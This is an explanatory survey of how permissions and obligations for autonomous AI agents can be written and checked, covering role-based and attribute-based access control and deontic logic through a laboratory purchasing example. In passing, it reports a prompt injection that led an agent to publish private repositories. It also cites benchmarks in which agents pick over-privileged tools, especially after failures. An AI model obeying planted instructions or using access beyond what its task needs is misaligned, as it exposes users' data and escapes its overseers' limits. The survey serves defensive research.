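# Machine-checkable permissions and obligations for agents that choose their own actions

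## The question, the vocabulary and one example

A norm is a rule that makes an action or outcome permitted, obligatory or prohibited for some agent under some condition. Speed limits, expense policies and the terms of a software licence are all norms. Most norms exist only as text for people to interpret. A norm becomes machine-checkable when someone writes it in a language precise enough for a program to work out, from a record of events, whether an agent has complied. Interest in such languages has grown with AI agents. These are programs, now usually built around a large language model, that receive a goal, choose their own steps towards it and carry them out by calling tools that search databases, send messages or place orders.

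Two bodies of work are relevant to governing such an agent. Companies mostly rely on access control, particularly role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and gives users the permissions of the roles they hold. Academic research on normative multi-agent systems, which goes back to the 1990s, offers richer languages that can express obligations, deadlines, exceptions and rules for what happens after a violation. The open question is which parts of these languages are needed to govern an agent that chooses its own actions, and how much of what they express a program can check while the agent is running.

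### Why self-chosen plans complicate authorisation

An administrator can use a conventional program's code to decide what to authorise. A payroll program reads the same tables and calls the same bank interface every month, so the administrator can list the calls in advance and grant exactly those. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) contrast this fixed graph of calls with an agent's sequence of actions, which the agent puts together during the run from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever its tools return.

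The plan is therefore incomplete when the user delegates authority. The agent may find out only from its first results that it needs another database or tool. The initial grant has to be wide enough for the agent to explore and narrow enough to limit what it does next, though whoever writes the grant does not yet know what that will be. The US standards agency NIST has asked industry how to establish least privilege (the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs) for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes an authorisation framework for agents, calls methods that assume a predefined set of states impractical, because agents discover tools and other agents as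 they run.

A further difficulty would remain even if the agent announced its whole plan at the start: different routes to one goal need different permissions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant has to write a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both routes give an adequate report. Every permission in the hosted plan may be indispensable to that plan, and yet the task never needed them. Write Π_q(g) for the set of plans that reach goal g with at least quality q, A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires, and G for the permissions the agent currently holds. The agent should then look for a plan

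π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

and propose a wider grant, a reduced outcome or a clarification of the task only if it finds none. Note that A takes a plan as its argument. The phrase "the permissions this task needs" has no definite meaning until someone has picked the plan, and here that someone is the agent.

In practice, people respond by giving agents too much access or by having them ask for permission too often. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant with a classic access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token gives it about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led an agent with this kind of access to publish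 its user's private repositories. The attack would have failed if the token had allowed the agent only to read one repository. But that token would not be enough if the user then asked the assistant to repair a broken build, which requires changing code. The assistant could ask a human to approve each extra permission, but Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns of this consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving.

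*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose lower-privilege tools on their own when those are enough. It ran eleven models through 544 simulated scenarios, each offering three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. Six models chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the lower-privilege ones. The rate ranged from 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B to under 10% for the best three. Failures made this choice more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Newer models have since replaced these, and the benchmark measures a preference under artificial conditions, so the figures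 don't show how often real deployments go wrong. They do suggest that agents are least likely to keep to lower-privilege tools when their first attempts fail, which is also when their plans are most likely to change.

Even a well-chosen grant can fail to capture what its author cared about. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is authorized to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, allowing each to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. A retry after a timeout can also lead to a second purchase, since the first order may have gone through. Checking a single call can't reveal the excess. The rule covers the whole task, so a program that checks it needs the task's history.

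### Terms for rules

According to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a complete prescription specifies whom it addresses, what action it concerns, the circumstances in which it applies and its mood, which can be obligation, prohibition or permission. The opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), adopts this scheme. An obligation requires an agent to do something, usually before a deadline, and a prohibition requires it to refrain. An agent has weak permission for an action if nothing forbids it, and strong permission if some rule explicitly allows it. Software that refuses every request no rule covers therefore requires strong permission. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gives these terms formal meanings.

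Engineers tend to use "permission" more narrowly. Parkinson and colleagues use it to mean an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one repository, and they call the policy decision that confers it a grant. In the terms above, this is a strong permission for one kind of operation on one resource.

Permission also differs from institutional power, the capacity to change rights and duties by an act. A priest whose church forbids him to marry a certain couple may still have the power to do so. If he performs the ceremony, the marriage is valid, and he faces a reprimand. Likewise, a purchasing agent could bind its employer by placing an order the employer had prohibited.

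A contrary-to-duty obligation arises when another norm has been violated. For example, a driver who has caused an accident must stop and give their name. A norm conflict occurs when two norms that apply to the same action cannot both be followed, or contradict each other on whether the action is allowed.

In a normative multi-agent system, autonomous agents are subject to explicit norms that they may be able to violate. *Institutional AI* (2026) tests governance rules on language models that run competing firms in a simulated market. It traces research on normative multi-agent systems to the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. A designer imposed these constraints in advance to prevent coordination failures while leaving each agent room to decide for itself. Later researchers turned norms into explicit objects that a system can represent, reason about and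 revise.

Rules that agents can break are useful because the alternative, regimentation, does not always work. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by blocking the action, as a ticket gate keeps people without tickets off a platform. Andrighetto and colleagues' volume points out that this suits some prohibitions but fails for obligations, because no barrier can make an autonomous agent act. A specification that only rules out illegal behaviour also leaves a system without instructions for handling that behaviour if it occurs.

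In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn that builders of language-model agents risk reinventing what researchers in this older field already know. The warning is fair, but their own comparison raises one reservation. Classic agents ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, while nobody can easily inspect what a language model has learned. Methods that place norms inside the agent's reasoning are therefore harder to carry over to language models than methods that check its conduct from outside.

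### Terms for checking

Checking an agent from outside begins with a trace, the time-ordered record of events that a monitor observes. A monitor reports whether a trace violates a norm, and an enforcer also blocks or causes actions to keep the trace compliant. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) makes the same distinction between a detection monitor, which recognises an invalid execution, and an enforcer, which can transform it into a valid one.

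How much an enforcer can do depends on its connection to the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a study of how to enforce European data protection law by program, calls events observable if the system reports them to the enforcer, suppressable if the enforcer can prevent them and causable if it can bring them about. For example, if a policy bans using personal data without prior consent, an enforcer that can suppress data use can guarantee compliance, at worst by stopping all use. Stopping all use is rarely acceptable, so a stricter standard, called transparency, requires the enforcer to step in only where the policy would otherwise be violated. An agent can also miss a deadline by doing nothing, which an enforcer that only reacts to actions cannot prevent. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, therefore work with proactive enforcers,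 which can issue commands at any time.

A policy engine is a program outside the agent that decides whether a requested action may go ahead. The agent asks to call a tool, the engine compares the request with its rules, and a separate component allows or blocks the call. Engines differ in how much information they use, from the request alone to the whole history of the task.

### A purchasing agent for a laboratory

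Suppose a laboratory puts an agent in charge of keeping its supplies stocked. The agent can search catalogues, place and pay for orders, file records and send messages. It decides for itself what to buy, when and from whom, subject to five rules.

- **Rule A.** It may spend up to 5,000 euros a day in total.
- **Rule B.** It must not order from unapproved suppliers.
- **Rule C.** It must file a record of each order within 24 hours.
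- **Rule D.** If it has ordered from an unapproved supplier, it must alert the compliance officer within one hour; otherwise it must not alert the officer.
- **Rule E.** When a critical reagent runs out, it must order it within four hours from any supplier that has it.

Rule A is worded as a permission but works as a cap. Because it says "in total", it covers the day's total across all orders, including those placed by any helper agents the purchasing agent delegates to. Rule B is a prohibition that applies to each order separately. Rule C creates a new obligation, with its own deadline, each time the agent orders something. Rule D combines a prohibition for the ordinary case with a contrary-to-duty obligation, which the agent incurs only by breaking rule B. Rule E is an obligation triggered by an event on the shelf rather than by anything the agent did.

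The rules can collide. If only an unapproved supplier has the reagent, the agent cannot respect both B and E. If the reagent costs more than remains of the day's 5,000 euros, it cannot respect both A and E. Nothing in the list assigns a priority. Here is a trace in which the agent meets the first of these collisions:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 08:40 | The agent orders glassware for 4,300 euros from an approved supplier |
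| Monday 10:00 | A critical reagent runs out |
| Monday 11:30 | The agent orders the reagent for 600 euros from the only supplier that has it, which is unapproved |
| Monday 12:10 | The agent alerts the compliance officer |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The agent files a record of the glassware order |

Spending on Monday comes to 4,900 euros, so the agent respects rule A. If the reagent had cost 800 euros, the agent could have satisfied E only by breaking A. The agent orders the reagent 90 minutes after the shortage, which satisfies E, and the alert follows 40 minutes after the order, which satisfies D. The glassware record arrives 40 minutes before its deadline. But the agent never files a record of the reagent order, so it violates rule C at 11:30 on Tuesday. No event appears in the trace at that moment, so a monitor needs a clock to detect the violation.

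The order at 11:30 on Monday is the entry that readers could dispute. It is lawful if E overrides B, and otherwise it is a violation that the agent then reported. Rule D applies either way, because the order itself triggers it, whether or not the order breaches rule B. The laboratory's managers may never have considered whether they want an alert about an emergency purchase they regard as lawful, and writing the rule in a formal language forces them to decide.

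### Three tests

Any language or system for governing this agent faces three tests. The first is whether it can express each of the five rules without losing part of the meaning. Such a loss is easy to overlook. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general, so a mail service that correctly validates the credential would also deliver mail to Bob. The rule "Order from approved suppliers, within the day's budget" can shrink to "may order" in the same way.

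Another question is what a system does when norms conflict. Lawyers have principles for this, listed in Andrighetto and colleagues' volume: a more specific rule prevails over a more general one, a rule from a higher authority over one from a lower authority, and a later rule over an earlier one. Specificity does not settle the conflict between B and E because neither rule is a special case of the other. An order for paper towels from an unapproved supplier falls under B alone, and an order for the reagent from an approved supplier falls under E alone. The other principles depend on who issued each rule and when, so a system can apply them only if its language can express those facts.

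The last test is what a monitor can check at runtime. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith write in *Monitoring norms* (2018) that a norm may be impossible to verify either because the monitor cannot observe the relevant conditions or actions, or because the computation is too hard. They call a monitor partial if it cannot tell some different traces apart. If the purchasing agent can pay with a card whose charges appear a week later, nobody can check rule A on the day of the purchase. If no sensor watches the shelf, nobody knows when rule E's four hours begin. Deadlines help because they fix the moment of violation. An agent with a duty to file a record "eventually" can always still meet it later. Enforcing a rule is also a separate problem from checking it. A program can enforce rule B just by blocking an order, but to enforce rule E it would have to place one, which means choosing a supplier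 and spending the laboratory's money itself.

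## Role-based access control

According to NIST's *RBAC Library*, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn published the first formal model of role-based access control (RBAC) in 1992, and a US standards committee adopted a descendant of it as INCITS 359 in 2004. The definitions below come from the proposal that led to that standard, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001), by Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues.

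### The reference model

Core RBAC starts from four sets: USERS, ROLES, OPS (operations, such as reading or ordering) and OBS (the objects they act on, such as files or accounts). A permission approves an operation on an object, and the pair (op, ob) represents it here. The formal definition lets one permission bundle several pairs, but the function that decides on access looks at single pairs. An administrator maintains two relations, where PRMS is the set of permissions:

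- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES records which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES records which permissions belong to which roles.

Both relations are many-to-many. To work, a user opens a session s and activates some of their roles. The set of active roles is written session_roles(s), and the session has every permission that belongs to at least one of them. A user with a powerful role can leave it inactive until a task requires it.

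When the user asks to perform operation op on object ob, a function called CheckAccess returns true if and only if

there is a role r ∈ session_roles(s) such that ((op, ob), r) ∈ PA.

The program searches the active roles for the pair and permits the request only if it finds the pair there. The answer depends only on the active roles and on PA, not on the time of day, the user's purpose or any earlier requests.

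Ferraiolo and colleagues restrict "user" to human beings for simplicity, but note that the concept extends to autonomous agents. An AI agent can therefore be a user with its own roles.

With a role hierarchy, an administrator doesn't have to list shared permissions separately for each role. The hierarchy is a partial order on roles, where r₁ ≥ r₂ means that r₁ has all the permissions of r₂ and that every user of r₁ also counts as a user of r₂. For example, a head buyer can inherit all of a buyer's permissions. Under the proposal, products may differ in whether activating a senior role also activates the junior ones.

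### Separation of duty

Separation of duty splits a sensitive process between people so that no one can commit fraud alone. The static form limits which roles a user can hold. An administrator writes it as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from rs. For example, a company with four purchasing roles could set n = 3, so that nobody holds more than two of them. If the roles form a hierarchy, inherited roles count too.

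The laboratory needs a constraint of this kind because an agent with both the buyer and supplier approver roles could approve any supplier and then order from it without breaking rule B. The pair ({buyer, supplier approver}, 2) prevents this.

Dynamic separation of duty uses the same kind of pair but limits which roles a user can activate together. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of someone who may work as a cashier and as a cashier supervisor, but must close the cash drawer and drop the cashier role before taking up the supervisor role. Their formula tests each session separately, so a user who opened two sessions, one in each role, would satisfy it.

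Dropping a role also protects less with a language model than with a cashier. An agent can read confidential data in one role, then drop that role and activate another that sends email, with the data still in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose constraints that depend on the session's history. Once an agent has had access to sensitive data, its session carries a label recording that access until someone discards the agent's context, and any sub-agents inherit the label. One such constraint forbids a session from ever combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

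Separation of duty relies on users having different interests. If a purchasing agent started two helper agents with separate accounts to pursue its own goal, they would pass the static check, but the second would provide only weak oversight of the first.

### Rules A and B as roles

Rule B, which bans orders from unapproved suppliers, fits the model well. Each supplier's ordering account is an object, and PA contains ((order, s), buyer) for every approved supplier s. The agent holds only the buyer role, so when it tries to order from an unapproved supplier, CheckAccess finds no matching pair and refuses. The prohibition is represented only by the missing permission, and the system regiments it by blocking the order.

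A role can restrict an agent to certain suppliers only if the ordering software treats suppliers as separate objects. Many agents instead have a single ordering tool that takes the supplier and the amount as arguments, so permission to call that tool covers every supplier.

Rule A, the daily limit of 5,000 euros, is harder to express. An operation in RBAC is a program, so a developer could write one that places orders of up to 5,000 euros and rejects larger ones, and the administrator could give buyers permission to run it. But if the agent orders equipment for 3,000 euros in the morning and again in the afternoon, the program accepts both orders, and the day's total of 6,000 euros exceeds the daily limit.

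No choice of roles can enforce the 5,000-euro daily limit. Placing an order changes neither PA nor the active roles, so if CheckAccess permits an order once, it permits the same order again. Lowering the limit per order doesn't help, because for any limit c, an agent that places ⌊5000/c⌋ + 1 orders of c euros exceeds the daily total. With a limit of 1,000 euros, six orders are enough. That limit would also block Monday's 4,300-euro glassware order, which rule A allows.

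The laboratory could run a script that adds up spending and changes the agent's permissions. After the glassware order, 700 euros remain. If the script revokes the buyer role, the agent can't place the lawful 600-euro reagent order, but if the script leaves the role in place, the agent can place a 3,000-euro order. The script would have to replace the permission with one that covers orders up to 700 euros, and update that limit after every purchase. The script would then be enforcing rule A, and RBAC would only apply the permissions it sets.

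### Why rules C, D and E have no counterpart

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996), by Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, describes permissions as always positive, meaning that they let their holder do something. It leaves duties, which are tasks a user is obliged to perform, out of even its advanced models because they needed more research. It also places outside RBAC the control of sequences of operations, such as the steps a purchase requisition must go through before anyone issues an order. Later models attach duties to permissions, but core RBAC has no duties.

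Role-based access control cannot express the obligation in Rule C. The administrator can give the agent the permission it needs to file records, but an agent that never files one violates no rule in the model. CheckAccess runs only when someone makes a request, so it cannot detect that the record of the reagent order is missing. The model also has no clock and no list of outstanding obligations.

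Role-based access control can't express either half of Rule D, the duty to alert the compliance officer or the violation that triggers it. If the buyer role includes permission to alert the officer, the agent can send alerts even when it has made no improper order. Without that permission, it can't send the required alert. The rule makes the alert depend on an earlier order, and PA can't express that condition. As for the violation, the system either refuses an order from an unapproved supplier or, if the agent pays through some other channel, has no record of it.

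Rule E is triggered by an event on the shelf, which core RBAC does not detect. Even giving the agent permission to comply is awkward. The administrator could create an emergency buyer role that may order from any supplier, but Sandhu and colleagues' base model lets users decide for themselves which of their roles to activate. An agent with the emergency role could use it to buy paper towels when there is no shortage. Someone could assign the role only during shortages, but that person would then be applying a condition that the policy does not contain.

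### Strengths of a model that only grants

The same simplicity makes RBAC easy to inspect. To find out what the purchasing agent can do, an auditor lists its roles and then each role's permissions. Sandhu and colleagues contrast this with Unix groups, where finding a group's permissions generally requires searching the whole file system. The NIST proposal requires products to list a user's roles and a role's users, but it makes listing a role's permissions optional because many well-accepted products couldn't do it. This kind of review is particularly valuable for an agent that picks its own steps, because the auditor gets an upper bound on the agent's actions without predicting its plan.

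Revocation is also simple, because removing one pair from UA takes away everything the agent had through that role. Ferraiolo and colleagues specify that any session using the role ends, but they also allow products to let such sessions finish normally. The difference matters for an agent whose session lasts for days. Neither choice cancels a request that has already been sent. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the agent's credential does not stop a service from finishing a request it is already processing.

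Core RBAC also allows few norm conflicts. Adding a role or a permission can only widen access, so one role can never forbid what another permits. Constraints can conflict with the role hierarchy. For example, under the constraint above, no user could hold a role senior to both buyer and supplier approver. But the administrator discovers this when assigning users, before any agent starts work. Some products add negative permissions, which the proposal neither includes nor rules out, and these reintroduce conflicts. Core RBAC avoids the conflict between B and E only because it can't express E, so the system refuses the order and the laboratory remains without its reagent.

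In *Configuring Role-Based Access Control to Enforce Mandatory and Discretionary Access Control Policies*, Osborn, Sandhu and Munawer (2000) used role-based access control to reproduce the two traditional approaches named in the title. Mandatory access control, familiar from military systems, gives users and documents labels such as Unclassified and Secret. A session may read documents at or below its own label and write to documents at or above it, so information never flows to a lower label. The construction creates a read role and a write role for each label, orders the read roles like the labels and the write roles in reverse, and requires each session to activate a matching pair. A Secret session then inherits the right to read Unclassified documents but not to write to them. Osborn et al. prove that this configuration enforces both restrictions.

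Role-based access control can also implement discretionary access control, where the owner of each object decides who may use it. This requires many administrative roles, which let their holders change other roles, because every object may have a different owner.

These results support the common description of RBAC as "policy-neutral", but with two reservations. The mandatory construction needs a constraint on which roles can be assigned an object's read and write permissions, and the NIST proposal has no such constraints. More importantly for the purchasing agent, both traditional approaches decide only who may access what, so reproducing them does not help RBAC express rules C, D and E.

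### Attribute-based access control

Attribute-based access control decides by testing conditions on the user, the operation, the object and the surroundings. Policy languages such as XACML, Rego and Cedar can express such conditions. For the laboratory, a policy could permit an order if

supplier.approved = true and amount ≤ 5,000.

When the laboratory approves a new supplier, someone updates that supplier's record, and the policy stays the same. The policy can also use the arguments of a call, so it works with a single ordering tool. It can include an emergency exception that permits orders from unapproved suppliers if the item is a critical reagent with no stock left. The agent then has the permission it needs to comply with rule E, but only during an actual shortage.

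Conditions also help when an agent serves several people. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent has the officer's permissions, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. It should use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares. An RBAC session instead combines the permissions of one user's roles. An attribute-based policy could require that every member of the channel be allowed to read the data, though the paper warns that any implementation will be complex.

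Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a system that checks conditions on a tool call's arguments and on outside state before allowing the call, then filters the results. They work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system. They gave agents built on four models tasks in mock versions of two business applications. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent's context or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, over 3,621 trials, 57.6% of runs failed when the agents had only prompt instructions, and 0.2% failed with the system in place. With the system, the agents completed fewer tasks (60.9%, down from 79.1%), but the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

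That evaluation did not cover limits on totals or rules about time, and this is where attribute-based control remains weak. The policy above still lets the two 3,000-euro orders through. The laboratory could add an attribute for the day's spending and require

spent_today + amount ≤ 5,000.

The second order then fails, provided that another program keeps spent_today correct, because checking an attribute that summarizes past events does not update it. If two helper agents each request 3,000 euros at the same moment, both checks may read a total of zero and pass. Zhou and Zhang address this by checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step, and some policy engines for agents track budgets over a history in this way. Millstone and colleagues also note that rules about time or counts need a trustworthy, ordered record of events.

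Attribute-based policies often include explicit denials too, so two rules can conflict over the same order. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the most restrictive rule applies. If the laboratory wrote rule B as a denial and the emergency exception as a permission, the denial would always override the permission, so the laboratory would have to write the exception into the denial's condition.

Attribute-based control still has RBAC's basic limitation, because it too only evaluates requests. It can permit the agent to file a record, alert the officer or buy the reagent, but if the agent does none of these things, there is no request to evaluate.

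### Roles and scopes for AI agents in practice

Agents mostly reach their tools through access controls that companies built for people and conventional software. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for discovering and calling tools. According to Booth and colleagues, MCP mainly authorises agents through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. The program receives a token with scopes, labels for what it may do. A scope resembles an RBAC permission attached to a token instead of a role, and it has a similar weakness. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises scopes for naming the operation but not its arguments. Newer extensions can carry finer conditions. Fisher and Galluzzo mention one, Rich Authorization Requests, in their NIST blog post, but they describe broad, role-based entitlements as a continuing problem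 that agents are about to make worse.

Companies often don't give agents their own user identities, which the UA relation assumes. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals from January 2026. Respondents could name several arrangements; 43% said their organisation's agents used shared service accounts, 31% said agents operated under a human user's identity, and 36% reported dedicated agent identities. When agents share an account, its list of roles doesn't show what any one agent is for, and separation-of-duty checks can't distinguish between the account's users. Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and only 22% said they applied their access framework to agents very consistently. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, financed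 the survey and helped write the questions, so the opinions on how serious the problem is deserve some caution.

Excessive permissions were common before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. People and fixed scripts leave most of the extra permissions unused, but an agent may use them, either because its plan involves them or because someone has planted an instruction in the text it reads, as reportedly happened in the GitHub attack that exposed private repositories.

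Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much roles reduce exposure, using tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 types of permission. The baseline was an agent with all 15 permissions, with riskier ones weighted more heavily. Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of that exposure. A small language model trained on 500 tasks then predicted the permissions needed for 100 others from their descriptions. Also applying these predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. Part of the gain came from withholding permissions that tasks needed, which happened in 21% of the test tasks, more than twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The gap still suggests that most of the excess exposure comes from permissions that a role needs over time but a single task does not.

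Another option is to leave the surplus in place and tell the agent about it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios on eight models, with each tool's privilege level stated in its description. Unnecessary use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, or about half. Unrelated information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, but even the best configuration completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

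## Deontic logic

Access control evaluates requests, so it cannot express a duty. Deontic logic takes duty as its basic notion. Georg Henrik von Wright gave the subject its modern symbolic form in 1951 by treating "obligatory" and "permitted" much as logicians already treated "necessary" and "possible". His proposal grew into standard deontic logic, which remains the benchmark, though mostly as a system to improve on. A laboratory would meet the puzzles that exposed the system's flaws as soon as it tried to write down rules B and D.

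### The standard system

The language adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic: Op means that p is obligatory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, O is enough to define permission and prohibition:

- Pp is short for ¬O¬p. Something is permitted if its negation is not obligatory.
- Fp is short for O¬p. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory.

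Besides the rules of propositional logic, the system has two axioms and a rule of inference:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p, so obligations never conflict
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem

A further rule, inheritance, follows from these. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. Whatever an obligation logically entails is therefore obligatory too. Many of the problems described below come from inheritance.

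The usual semantics uses possible worlds. Relative to each world, one or more worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory holds in them. Op is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. Axiom D is valid because, if it failed, both p and ¬p would hold in an acceptable world. The actual world need not be acceptable, so Op does not imply p, and agents can violate their obligations. Let u stand for "the agent orders from an unapproved supplier". Rule B is then O¬u, which means that no acceptable world contains such an order, although Monday's world does.

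This system cannot consistently represent the clash between rules B and E. When only an unapproved supplier has the reagent, rule E in effect requires u, so both Ou and O¬u hold, contrary to D. Without D, the two clashing purchasing rules would oblige the agent to do everything, including emptying the account, a result logicians call deontic explosion. Since ¬u entails u → q for any q, inheritance turns O¬u into O(u → q), and K combines this with Ou to give Oq. Systems that block the explosion by weakening one of the principles involved also lose ordinary inferences about obligations unrelated to the clash.

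### A contradiction from rules B and D

Rule D causes a contradiction even without rule E. Let a stand for "the agent alerts the compliance officer", ignoring the one-hour deadline.

1. O¬u (rule B)
2. O(¬u → ¬a) (rule D, when the agent has behaved)
3. u → Oa (rule D, when it has not)
4. u (the order at 11:30 on Monday)
5. O¬a (from 1 and 2, by K)
6. Oa (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
7. ¬O¬a (from 6, by D), which contradicts line 5

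In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle with four premises: a man ought to go and help his neighbours, he ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, he ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, and he doesn't go. The premises look consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

O governs the whole conditional in line 2 but only the consequent in line 3. Writing both lines in the same form removes the contradiction but makes the changed line redundant. If line 3 becomes O(u → a), it follows from line 1, but so does O(u → ¬a), so the duty to alert has lost its content. If line 2 becomes ¬u → O¬a, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false antecedent is always true. It would then hold on Monday whatever the laboratory had decided about alerts.

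Adding clock times works for rule D, which then requires the agent to stay silent before 11:30 and speak afterwards, but it doesn't help with rules of the same shape that involve no change over time. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, repeat a known example: there ought to be no dogs; if there are none, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be a sign; and there are dogs. A catalogue that should list no unapproved suppliers, but must flag any it does list, has the same structure. So does part of European data protection law, according to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026).

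### Ross's paradox and free choice

Rule C obliges the agent to file a record of each order. Let r stand for filing the record and d for deleting the order from the log. Since r entails r ∨ d, Or implies O(r ∨ d) by inheritance, so the agent ought to file the record or delete the order. Alf Ross pointed this out in 1941 with the example that if someone ought to post a letter, they ought to post it or burn it.

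Some logicians defend the inference. They say that the original duty Or still holds, so an agent that deletes the order violates it, and that the weaker statement merely sounds odd because nobody who knew the stronger one would make it. This answer works well for a monitor that checks the rules as written. It works less well for software that derives obligations and passes them to an agent as tasks, because the agent could complete a derived task by deleting the order. A related puzzle, the Good Samaritan, is a more serious problem. Suppose a careless author writes "the agent must place and report the unapproved order" as O(u ∧ a), meaning only that the agent must report the order it has placed. Inheritance then yields Ou, a duty to place the order.

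Permission has the opposite problem, in that people infer more from it than the system allows. Someone who hears "you may order from Alfa or Beta" takes both suppliers to be allowed. The corresponding principle, free choice, is P(p ∨ q) → Pp ∧ Pq. Standard deontic logic lacks it, and the obvious fix is to add it. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, sets this principle beside one that the system already has, Pp → P(p ∨ q). Together they give:

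1. Pp (say, the agent may order pipettes)
2. P(p ∨ q) (from 1, because p entails p ∨ q)
3. Pq (from 2, by free choice)

Since q can be any proposition, if anything is permitted, everything is. The standard system guarantees that any tautology is permitted, so adding free choice makes even a contradiction permitted. The standard system denies this, so the enlarged system is inconsistent even before any rules are written.

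One way out is to block step 2, as Johan van Benthem did in 1979. He read "p is permitted" as meaning that, necessarily, all normative demands are met whenever p is true. Free choice then holds, and permission for p no longer implies permission for q. But permission for an act now implies permission for every more specific version of it. A permission to order supplies would cover ordering them from an unapproved supplier, so the laboratory could not truthfully grant it without including every condition in the description of the act. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) instead gives explicit permission its own operator and accepts free choice only in a guarded form, so that the permission still has to come from explicit norms.

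### Permission by silence and permission by rule

The laboratory's five rules don't mention borrowing a reagent from the team next door, so the agent has weak permission to do it but not strong permission. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with house rules that let residents choose whether to have cats (strong permission) but don't mention bobcats (weak permission).

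Standard deontic logic cannot express this difference. It has only one permission operator, and under one of its theorems everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, which leaves no category for matters the rules never addressed. The logic also does not treat silence as permission. A program given the five rules can derive neither that borrowing is forbidden nor that it is permitted. It needs an extra convention to get weak permission, namely that whatever it fails to prove forbidden is allowed.

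A default-deny engine refuses whatever no rule allows, so it needs strong permissions, which *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) represents as conclusions of explicit permissive rules. If the engine accepted weak permission, which allows whatever no rule forbids, any tool the agent discovered during a run would be allowed until a rule forbade it.

By axiom D, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so rule E implies permission for the emergency purchase. The engine would still refuse the purchase because it denies by default. Anyone who writes an obligation for an agent behind such an engine therefore has to write a matching permission too, or the software will prevent the agent from fulfilling the obligation.

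### Ensuring an outcome and leaving it possible

An agent that chooses its own means often receives permissions that describe outcomes rather than actions. These permissions are ambiguous when other agents also affect the outcome. Shi gives the example of a new factory on a river. Another factory upstream may release up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams. The city permits the new factory to release any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". The new factory's limit is 40 grams if the amount it releases must ensure that the fish survive, but 100 grams if that amount need only leave their survival possible.

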